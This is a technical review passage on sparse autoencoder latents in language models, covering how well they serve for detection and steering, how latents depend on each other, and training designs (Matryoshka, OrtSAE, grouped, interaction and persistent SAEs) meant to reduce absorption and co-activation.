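Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied how Pythia-70M chooses a plural verb after a plural subject. One latent seemed to respond to plural nouns for people, such as "children", rather than to plural nouns in general. The model used another latent to produce a plural verb only when other words separated the subject from the verb. A plural detector built on the first latent would miss "shovels", though "plural" would be an understandable label for either latent.

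In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested detection more broadly, on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, they trained a linear classifier on the Gemma-2-9B latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. Classifiers with more latents did better on average. Higher L0 also helped, while SAE width mattered little.

Even SAE classifiers that used 128 latents did not consistently beat simple methods trained on the raw activations. For each of 113 tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues compared several methods and selected the one that did best on validation data. When they added SAE classifiers to the options, they selected one for 14 tasks, and average performance on new data fell slightly. The SAE classifiers also brought no overall improvement when training data were scarce or unbalanced, or when some labels were wrong.

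Dependence between latents is only one possible reason for this result. Peng and colleagues point out that an SAE reconstructs its input imperfectly, so its latents contain less information than the original activations. Whatever the cause, someone who already knows the concept and has labelled examples should normally train a classifier on the activations directly. Mueller and colleagues came to the same conclusion.

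Adding latents can also make a detector worse on new text, because some of them track things that merely accompany the concept in the training texts. One of the 113 tasks was to recognise whether an English sentence contains the phrase "living room". The eight latents most useful for this on the training text included one labelled as mentions of living rooms and another labelled as objects and materials in scientific experiments. Kantamneni and colleagues then tested the classifier on sentences in a different language, measuring the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Keeping only the latent whose label a language model ranked as most relevant raised this probability by 0.024. On a harder task about whether a passage answers a question, cutting eight latents to one raised it by 0.052.

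Correlated concepts make it harder to find the right latent. If two yes-or-no concepts are each present in half of the texts and have a correlation of 0.5, exactly one of them is present in 25% of texts. At a correlation of 0.9, that falls to 5%, so a latent for the wrong concept would look almost as good as a latent for the right one.

Mueller and colleagues tested this by varying how often sentences about science were also positive in tone. At each level of correlation, they trained new SAEs and picked the latent that best tracked each concept. They then tested these latents on sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated. For one SAE design, and for ordinary supervised classifiers, results stayed about level up to a correlation of 0.5 and then got worse. Sparse shift autoencoders, which train on the differences between pairs of sentences, kept performing well until the two concepts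 always occurred together.

This test is too narrow to justify relying on the 0.5 threshold elsewhere. The supervised classifiers had the same weakness, so correlated training text is a problem for detection in general, not only for SAEs.

### Steering changes more than the label says

When Mueller and colleagues steered one latent, the unrelated effects together were on average larger than the intended one. They also compared the effects of different latents on a single concept, dividing the effect of the concept's own latent by the summed effects of the latents for unrelated concepts. This ratio averaged between 0.21 and 0.42, depending on the model and the SAE.

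Each sum covers seven to nine other latents, so a low ratio doesn't mean that the concept's own latent was weak. At a ratio of 0.25 with eight others, each of the others would have had, on average, half the effect of the concept's own latent, which is still far too much for changing one thing at a time.

The side effects were predictable, however, because the effects of two latents added up. Mueller and colleagues take this as evidence that the latents act on separate subspaces. Suppose steering the "science" latent raises the log-odds of science by 2 and of positive tone by 0.5, while steering the "positive" latent raises the log-odds of positive tone by 1 and doesn't affect science. Steering the "positive" latent down half as strongly would then cancel the unwanted change in tone. This would work only if the effects are also proportional to steering strength, and only for side effects that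 someone has measured.

The best latent in a TopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B was more selective, changing its own concept by about 1.2 times as much as all unrelated concepts combined. Sparsity also seems to make steering more selective. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) compared an autoencoder with an L1 penalty to an otherwise identical one with an L2 penalty, which doesn't push activations to exactly zero. Both could steer three language models towards a chosen class, but the L1 version disturbed the other classes less. The method adjusts a whole code rather than one latent, so this result is better evidence for sparse codes than for steering with single latents.

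Latents that look important before any intervention may have little effect when steered, or the opposite of the expected effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examined the ten latents with the largest discovery coefficients for each task. Researchers can estimate these coefficients without intervening on the model. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times larger than the effect of steering, and they had the wrong sign in 21–50% of cases, depending on the setting. An estimate based on the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to a tiny change in the latent, had the right sign in nearly every case, even for moderately large changes. Gradients are therefore a better basis than discovery coefficients for choosing a single latent to steer.

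The effect of steering a latent also depends on the strength used. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) studied a latent in Qwen3-1.7B that seemed to merit the label "AI self-disclaimer", based on the texts that activated it most. Without steering, the model gave such a disclaimer 87.5% of the time when asked about its identity. The disclaimers disappeared when the latent was increased to a high setting, although the label implied they should become more frequent. At half that setting, the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. Ronge and colleagues likewise found that steering in Llama 3.1 was sensitive to the layer, the strength and the context.

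Steering latents one at a time can also miss their combined effects. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen took three Qwen latents with nearly perpendicular decoder directions, labelled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer, and wonder or the cosmos. Subtracting any one of them at a strength of 500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Subtracting all three at that strength produced grammatical sentences with placeholder words instead of content, an effect the labels gave no reason to expect.

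Three subtractions also move the activation further than one, but the size of the change alone doesn't explain the damage. The combined change had a length of about 955, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared it with random directions at a strength of 1,000. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 completions after the joint subtraction and in 6 of 2,400 with the random directions.

It is less clear that ordinary recipes depend on these latents. The average activation on the prompts had a length of 1,577, so the joint subtraction removed far more than the latents were likely contributing. The experiment shows that pushing hard against all three directions is harmful. Setting the three latents to zero would better test whether the model relies on them.

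### Steering groups that fire together

If a concept involves several latents, steering them as a group might work better. Deng and colleagues tried this with Gemma-2-2B on three tasks:

- stating the capital, currency or language of ten countries
- translating eleven English words into Spanish, French or German
- changing eight English verbs, for example into the past tense, a synonym or capital letters

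The model could do all three without error. Deng and colleagues had formed groups of latents by linking correlated ones in adjacent layers. They searched these groups for one or more that represented the thing asked about, such as China, and others that represented the relation, such as "capital city of".

To steer the model, they set the latents for the original country or relation to zero and raised the latents for a different country or relation. The table shows how often the model then answered the substituted question.

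| Task | Replace the country or word | Replace the relation | Replace both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb changes | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The steering prompts were worded differently from the prompts used to find the groups, so the groups were not tied to one phrasing. For country facts, though, steering only the most influential latent in each group produced most of the effect.

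The groups of latents for country facts were fairly specific. Switching them off left the model's accuracy at 100% on other country questions and on verbs, and lowered it to 93% on translation. Switching off the verb groups lowered accuracy more, to 73% on country facts, 64% on translation and 63% on other verb questions. Deng and colleagues suggest that relations such as "past tense" are too broad for a specialised group of latents, and that the model may handle them in its attention heads instead.

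Deng and colleagues chose among the groups partly by hand and partly by the effect of switching them off, so these success rates don't show how often latents that fire together also work together. For example, after they switched off one group for China, the model answered a question about China's capital with Madrid, Warsaw or Rome, which suggests it had lost the country but kept the relation. For translation and verbs, no single group was enough, so they combined several.

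Solinsky and Pakhomov found that only some of the Pythia-70M latents that activate on plural nouns affect verb agreement when changed. These latents would all have high co-activation scores, even though they don't all share a function. Those that don't affect agreement may serve another purpose or none. Co-activation is therefore a good way to find latents to test jointly, but it can't replace the test.

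### Finding concepts and controlling them

Peng and colleagues argue that results like these count mainly against using SAEs for detection and steering, where the researcher starts with a known concept and needs to detect or control it reliably. They summarise an earlier evaluation with 500 concepts, in which four simple methods beat an SAE at detection, and prompting and fine-tuning beat it at steering.

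SAEs do better when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. For example, an SAE can propose concepts that might make people click on a news headline, such as protest, economic inequality or instructions on how to do something. Dependence between latents does less harm here, because the label is only a hypothesis. If two co-active latents lead to the same suggestion, the researcher loses a little time. Testing the concept on new headlines, without the SAE, can reveal whether the label is slightly wrong.

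This defence doesn't apply to a safety monitor that tracks one latent for months, or to a claim that a latent causes a behaviour. Peng and colleagues also mention newer work in which SAEs do better at acting on known concepts, so the division isn't permanent.

### A check to run before trusting a label

Suppose a company wants to use latent A, labelled "refund request", to sort customer messages. The following check has three steps and uses invented numbers.

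A list of latent A's partners can start with the latents that often fire with it, found by running the SAE over a million tokens of customer messages, leaving out start tokens. If A fires on 2,000 tokens, latent B ("angry customer") fires on 10,000, and both fire on 1,600, the overlap is 80 times the 20 tokens expected by chance. B fires on 80% of A's tokens, so most of the texts behind A's label probably came from angry customers. The list should also include latents whose decoder directions are similar to A's but which almost never fire with it, since absorption can produce such pairs.

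Researchers can compare texts with and without the partner latent by taking 50 random examples from each combination, instead of the strongest ones, and reading them without looking at the activations.

| Active latents | Tokens | Examples that ask for a refund | Estimated refund tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1,600 | 48 of 50 | 1,536 |
| A only | 400 | 15 of 50 | 120 |
| B only | 8,400 | 5 of 50 | 840 |

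A is right on 83% of the tokens where it fires, but on only 30% of those where the customer isn't angry. It also misses about 840 refund tokens on which only B fires, so it catches at most two-thirds of all refund tokens. The estimate of 840 is rough, because 5 of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 21%, but it would still be reason enough for the company not to rely on A alone.

Real messages differ in many ways besides anger, so it helps to write some pairs by hand. One message in a pair might ask for a refund calmly and the other angrily, in otherwise similar wording where possible. For comparison, it also helps to include angry messages that don't mention refunds.

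**Intervene on each latent and then on both.** On messages where both latents fire, set A to zero, then B, then both, and measure how the log-odds of a reply offering a refund change. The pattern matters more than any single number:

| A off | B off | Both off | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | −0.1 | −2.1 | A has its own effect |
| −0.2 | −0.2 | −2.0 | Each can compensate for the other |
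| −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.1 | The effect needs both |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | Neither matters much here |

Someone who tested only A would reach the same conclusion in the second and fourth rows, although the latents matter a great deal in the second. The joint test needs a control, because switching off two latents changes the activation more than switching off one. If the latents have perpendicular directions and strengths of 3 and 4, the total change has a length of 5, so random changes of length 5 make a fair comparison. If the company also plans to steer with A, it should test steering with B on and with B off, raising A only to values that occur in ordinary messages. It should also check a few unrelated properties of the reply, such as length and politeness.

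The list of partners can only include latents that the SAE has learned. If the SAE has blended anger into A, which a low L0 encourages, there may be no latent B. The handwritten pairs can still reveal the problem, because A will fire more strongly on the angry request than on the calm one. Adding a partner won't fix that detector, so the company would do better to train a classifier on labelled refund requests.

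## Interpreting latents in groups and training for less dependence

To address dependence between latents, some researchers train SAEs whose latents overlap less, some arrange latents so that specific ones don't displace general ones (a problem called absorption), and some build the dependence into the SAE. These aims can conflict, since fixing absorption makes general and specific latents activate together more often.

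### A penalty on latents made of shared parts

Leask and colleagues trained their meta-SAE on the decoder directions of a finished SAE. Levinson trains both SAEs at the same time, so that the meta-SAE can influence the main one. In the experiments on GPT-2 Large, the main SAE has 20,480 latents and the meta-SAE has only 1,800. That is too few to memorise each decoder direction, so the meta-SAE has to learn parts that many latents share.

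Training alternates between two phases. For ten steps, Levinson trains the main SAE and keeps the meta-SAE fixed. Each latent i adds a penalty to the loss according to how well the meta-SAE's reconstruction d̂ᵢ matches its decoder direction dᵢ:

pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

The loss increases by the average of these penalties times a strength λ₂. With σ² = 1, a squared error of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 0.90, and a squared error of 0.8 gives about 0.45. The main SAE can therefore lower its loss by moving a direction away from its reconstruction. Levinson then trains the meta-SAE for five steps on the new directions, so it learns any shared parts that the move created.

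This penalty doesn't count how often latents fire together, so Levinson measured that afterwards by averaging the absolute value of phi over all pairs of latents. Compared with an ordinary SAE trained on the same data, the best of nine settings (λ₂ = 0.3, σ² = 1) lowered this average by 7.5% and raised the reconstruction error by 9.3%. Replacing the real activations with the reconstruction increased the language model's loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary SAE.

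A stronger penalty had the opposite effect. At λ₂ = 1, average absolute phi rose by 2.6–3.8% and reconstruction error by 13–20%. Levinson's explanation is that such a strong penalty also separates directions that are similar because of real structure in the data.

Levinson also tested whether the penalty made latents easier to label. A language model was given a description of each latent and had to tell real examples from altered ones. Scores could range from −1 to 1, with 0 at chance. With the penalty, the average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248 (7.6%). But when Levinson paired each latent with its closest match in the other SAE, the penalised version scored higher in only 51.6% of pairs, so the typical latent became hardly any easier to label.

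One latent in the ordinary SAE covered both "too hot" and "me too", while the penalised SAE had a separate latent for each meaning. The descriptions of the separate latents were no better at identifying examples, scoring 0.68 and 0.17 compared with 0.73 for the original.

### Which baseline gives 7.5%?

The 7.5% reduction is relative to an ordinary SAE with an average absolute phi of 2.27 × 10⁻³, which puts the penalised SAE at about 2.10 × 10⁻³. To measure variation between training runs, Levinson trained four independent ordinary SAEs, which averaged 2.15 × 10⁻³ with a reported spread of only 0.01 × 10⁻³. The penalised SAE's phi was about 2.3% below that average.

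The other eight settings would show no reduction. A value below 2.15 × 10⁻³ is at least 5.3% below the original baseline, and the second-best setting was 4.4% below it.

Levinson does not explain why the original baseline is so much higher. It exceeds the other four by about 12 times the reported spread, so ordinary variation between runs is an unlikely cause. Levinson may have trained or measured the four SAEs differently from the original baseline, in which case they may not be a fair comparison for the penalised SAE either.

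A reduction of 2.3% would still be about five times the spread. But Levinson chose this setting partly for its low phi, and choosing it that way tends to exaggerate the benefit. Training several SAEs with and without the penalty, and measuring them all on the same tokens, would give a more reliable estimate. In Gemma 2 9B, the same setting raised the label score by 8.6%, but the effects on phi were small and mixed, and the SAEs had not finished training.

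### Pushing decoder directions apart

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) penalises similar decoder directions without using a meta-SAE. At each training step, it divides the latents at random into chunks of 8,192. For each latent, it finds the most similar decoder direction in the same chunk and squares the cosine similarity. It then adds the average of these squares, multiplied by a fixed coefficient, to the loss. With 65,536 latents there are eight chunks, so any two latents share a chunk in about one step in eight, and each step takes about an eighth of the computation needed to compare every pair.

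The nested example shows how this can reduce absorption. When the child latent absorbs the parent feature, its decoder direction is (0.71, 0.71), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the parent's direction, (1, 0). Changing the child's direction to (0, 1) removes the penalty, but the parent latent must then fire too, or the reconstruction will lack the parent feature. The two latents never fired together before, but now they would on the 10% of tokens that contain the child. Korznikov and colleagues measured the similarity of decoder directions but not how often latents fire together, so they did not test this prediction.

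They trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them at an L0 of 70. The average similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour was 2.7 times lower than in a BatchTopK SAE. Absorption fell by 65% and composition by 15%, while the SAE explained slightly less of the variance. Scores for automatic labels and sparse probing stayed about the same, so separating the directions more did not make the average latent easier to label.

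The absorption result is more convincing than the composition result, because the absorption test checks whether latents fire where they should. To measure composition, Korznikov and colleagues trained a meta-SAE on the decoder directions and recorded how much of their variance it explained. But pushing directions apart makes them harder to reconstruct from shared parts whether or not each latent has a single meaning.

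A direct penalty also treats a blended latent the same as one whose feature really is close to another, as the months are. *C²R* (2026) raises the related concern that applying the same penalty to all latents can destroy those for rare features. Its method constrains activations instead of decoder directions, and combining it with OrtSAE improved on OrtSAE alone.

### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in order from general to specific. Chanin and colleagues trained one with 32,768 latents in five levels. The first 128 latents had to reconstruct the activation on their own, as did the first 512, the first 2,048 and so on. Leaving out a term that keeps latents from going unused, the loss is

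L = ‖x − x̂₁₂₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₅₁₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₃₂₇₆₈‖²

where x̂₁₂₈ is the reconstruction from the first 128 latents. The early latents affect every term, so the loss favours using them for broad, common features.

Suppose the inner level in the nested example contains only the parent latent, and the child latent is added in a later level. If the parent latent does not fire when the child feature is present, the inner reconstruction misses both features on those tokens, and the average squared error is 0.2. If it does fire, the error is 0.1. The inner loss therefore penalizes absorption.

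But the inner level is itself an SAE with one latent for two features, which produces hedging. Tilting the parent latent towards the child lowers the inner error further, to about 0.07. Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging.

Korznikov and colleagues compared the three designs on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, again at an L0 of 70:

| Design | Variance explained | Absorption rate | Composition rate |
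|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 84.3% | 0.220 | 0.490 |
| OrtSAE | 83.6% | 0.095 | 0.340 |
| Matryoshka | 81.1% | 0.015 | 0.349 |

The Matryoshka SAE almost eliminated absorption but reconstructed the activations least accurately. The table doesn't include hedging, which is the main expected drawback of nesting.

Chanin and colleagues tried to balance hedging and absorption by giving the inner levels less weight. A weight of zero gives an ordinary SAE, with absorption, and a very large weight gives hedging. Hedging adds a positive amount of the child feature to the parent latent's encoder, while absorption adds a negative amount, so the two should cancel at the right weight. In a toy model with one parent and three children, they nearly cancelled when the inner loss had a weight of 0.25.

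In Gemma-2-2B, the best results on several benchmarks came from giving each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so that the smallest level has about a third of the weight of the largest. SAEs trained this way beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs at sparse probing and at targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether switching off latents affects only the intended class. Larger weights for the inner levels worked better on a related test of removing spurious correlations, and Chanin and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also show that a single weight can't always balance every parent and child, and suggest learning a separate weight for each latent.

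Nesting also doesn't guarantee that the same latents reappear when researchers retrain the SAE. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for latents that do. They repeatedly trained Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and estimated how much each latent in the smallest level contributed to the model's next-token loss. After each round, they kept the smallest set of latents that accounted for 90% of the total, copied only the encoder directions of that set into the next SAE, and reinitialized everything else. They ran seven rounds, and 197 latents were selected in both of the last two.

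SAEs built around this core did better on several benchmarks. But in the main results, the core latents were exempt from the sparsity limit, so the comparison with ordinary Matryoshka SAEs is less direct. A latent that is selected repeatedly is useful to the SAE, but it may still overlap with others.

### Latents that span a subspace

Dalili and Mahdavi, who proved the lower bound on how many single directions a multi-dimensional feature can require, propose replacing each latent with a small group of directions. Each group has several encoder directions and the same number of decoder directions. For each activation, the encoder computes one number per encoder direction, and these numbers can be negative. The SAE keeps the groups whose vectors of numbers have the largest norms and sets the rest to zero.

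One group with two directions could represent the whole circle of months, with January and July at opposite points and the other months between them. Sparsity isn't penalized within an active group, so using both coordinates adds no sparsity penalty over using one. Another penalty shrinks unneeded dimensions, so a group of four directions can still represent a two-dimensional feature.

They proved that this reverses the bias of the L1 penalty. If a single feature is spread evenly in all directions of its subspace, only one group is active at a time, and the penalty on dimensions is weak enough, the best solution puts the whole feature in one group. The proof covers only one feature, so it doesn't rule out a group that mixes unrelated features when there are many to represent.

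On layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, with the same training data, the grouped SAE had an absorption rate of 0.046, compared with 0.114 for the best of five standard designs. Its label score was 0.833, compared with 0.840 for the best standard design, and it explained 98.9% of the variance, compared with 99.3% for a standard TopK SAE. For Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi compared a grouped SAE with an existing standard one that had been trained on twice as many tokens. The absorption rate was 18.3% for the grouped SAE and 24.0% for the standard one, a smaller gap than on GPT-2 Small.

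A reader can label such a group as "months" and then plot its coordinates to see how the months are arranged. Labelling each coordinate separately would not work, because rotating the coordinates within the group gives an equally good solution. The coordinates still depend on each other, but this dependence no longer appears as co-activation between separate units.

### Decoders with interactions

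In all the designs so far, each active latent or group adds its own contribution to the reconstruction, whatever else is active. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add terms for pairs and triples of latents. Leaving out the triples, the reconstruction is

x̂ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ

where the second sum runs over pairs, bᵢⱼ is a direction for latents i and j together, and λ₂ is a learned strength. The pair term is zero unless both latents fire. There are about 134 million pairs in a dictionary of 16,384 latents, so Koromilas and colleagues build all the pair directions from a small set of shared ones, typically 64.

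In their example, an ordinary SAE can give "Starbucks" its own latent, which hides the company's connection to "star" and "coffee", or add those two latents, which doesn't distinguish the company from a text about coffee and stars. The pair term can add a direction that neither latent has alone. But a latent's effect on the reconstruction then depends on which other latents are active.

Across four language models and three SAE designs, the version with interactions reconstructed activations about as well as the ordinary one. Koromilas and colleagues also used the best single latent from each version to classify text. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was about 8 percentage points higher on average with interactions. The improvement was 11 to 12 points in GPT-2 Small but only 1 to 5 in Gemma-2-2B.

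They also measured the correlation between each pair's interaction strength and how often the two latents fired together. It was only 0.06, so co-activation was a poor guide to which pairs interacted in the decoder. They contrast this with a correlation of 0.82 between co-activation and the covariance of latents in an ordinary SAE. That contrast is less informative than it looks, because covariance is calculated from joint activity, whereas interaction strength is calculated only from the decoder's weights.

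Some of the interactions are interpretable. A language model judged 12% of 70,000 tested pairs to match the combined concept very well. Steering gives further support. Koromilas and colleagues added the two latents' separate directions to GPT-2's activations and measured how highly the model ranked a word for the combination, such as "Keystone" for Canada and oil. The directions from the new SAE worked better than those from an ordinary SAE for 21 of 27 concepts. This shows that training with interactions improved the separate directions, but it doesn't test the pair directions, which weren't used.

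In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) trained an SAE for the language model OpenLLaMA-3B together with a second component that predicts what the SAE misses. The component's linear part is a weighted sum of the latents, and its nonlinear part multiplies latents together. Reconstruction error fell by about 41%, from 0.275 to 0.162.

Most of this gain probably has little to do with interactions. At the end of training, the linear part accounted for 94% of the component's weight. Claflin also measured how much the language model's predictions changed when the reconstruction replaced its activations. The linear part alone reduced this change by 50.9%, the nonlinear part alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%. An ordinary decoder can already represent a weighted sum of latents, so the linear gain must come from extra capacity or easier training.

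The interactions were also hard to interpret. In an earlier version trained in stages, Claflin used another SAE to break the nonlinear part into 7,500 units. Changing one unit affected formal and emotional words in a way that depended on both properties (p = 0.027), but Claflin had picked that unit because it responded strongly to those properties. The texts that activated such units most strongly mostly contained closing brackets or words such as "that", which give little indication of what the units do.

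### Topic groups that last across tokens

An ordinary SAE processes each token separately, even though a subject usually continues for many tokens. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, give each latent a memory. If aⱼ(t) is latent j's activation on token t, its stored state is

hⱼ(t) = λⱼhⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ)aⱼ(t)

and the decoder reconstructs the activation from the states. The SAE learns λⱼ, which lies between 0 and 1, separately for each latent. At 0.9, about 35% of the state remains after ten tokens without further activity. At 0.13, roughly the typical value in Pythia-160M, less than 2% remains after two.

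Reconstruction was about as good as in ordinary SAEs. In Gemma-2-2B, the slowest 1% of latents carried most of the information about a text's subject. A classifier using their states to identify the subject scored 0.80, compared with 0.83 for all the latents and 0.56 for a random 1% (0.5 is chance). The slow latents had worse automatic labels than the fast ones, so they are more informative as a group than individually.

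Luo and colleagues built no links between latents into this design. They looked for groups afterwards by counting how often two latents fired within 16 tokens of each other and dividing by the number expected by chance. Each latent's partners were the latents with which it had the highest ratios. Some groups had clear topics, such as sports, clinical studies and family.

They then joined exam questions from different subjects to test whether the groups followed the subject. A latent's partners were more active when a new document continued the same subject than when it switched to another, and the difference lasted for up to 256 tokens. Random latents with similar firing rates and persistence showed no such difference. The partners also tracked the subject more strongly than the original latent did.

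This result doesn't show that persistence creates topic groups, because Li and colleagues also found broad groups by subject in an ordinary SAE when they counted which latents fired in the same block of text. Repeating the test on an ordinary SAE would show how much the memory adds.

### Is low co-activation a sound target?

Levinson argues that most dependence in a large dictionary comes from slight blending, which gives many pairs a small but nonzero phi. If so, separating latents better should lower the average, even if a few related pairs still fire together often. The higher label scores support this explanation. Levinson also found that the reduction came from pairs that fired together more often than chance, as expected if blending had decreased.

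But real concepts are correlated, so an accurate dictionary should have correlated latents, as the toy SAEs of Chanin and colleagues did when they had enough latents. Forcing those latents to be less correlated would have made the SAEs less accurate.

Choosing the dictionary with the lower phi can mean choosing the wrong one. In the nested example, absorption lowers the absolute value of phi from 0.41 to 0.22, but it also makes the parent latent miss a quarter of its cases.

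Combining features can have the same effect. If all nine combinations of the three colours and three shapes in the earlier example are equally common, separate latents for each colour and shape have an average absolute phi of 0.20, because two colours never occur together and neither do two shapes. Nine combined latents such as "blue square" have an average of 0.125. Levinson's penalty would probably discourage these combined latents, since a meta-SAE could rebuild them from shared parts, but choosing the penalty strength that gives the lowest phi could favour them.

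Similarity between decoder directions, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used to look for the right L0, is a safer warning sign in some settings. But it stops being independent evidence once training penalises it, as in OrtSAE. It also misses some combinations, as the pair latents of Anders and colleagues showed.

Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once doesn't settle the matter either, because it concerns whether one unit mixes meanings, not whether two units fire together.

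A better target would be for latents to depend on each other as much as the concepts they represent do. With labelled text, researchers could measure how often "medieval history" is present when "Byzantine Empire" is, and compare that with how often the two latents fire together. This would penalise both absorption, where latents fire together too rarely, and spurious co-activation, where they fire together too often. Average absolute phi can't penalise both. The comparison would need labels for many concepts, including rare ones.
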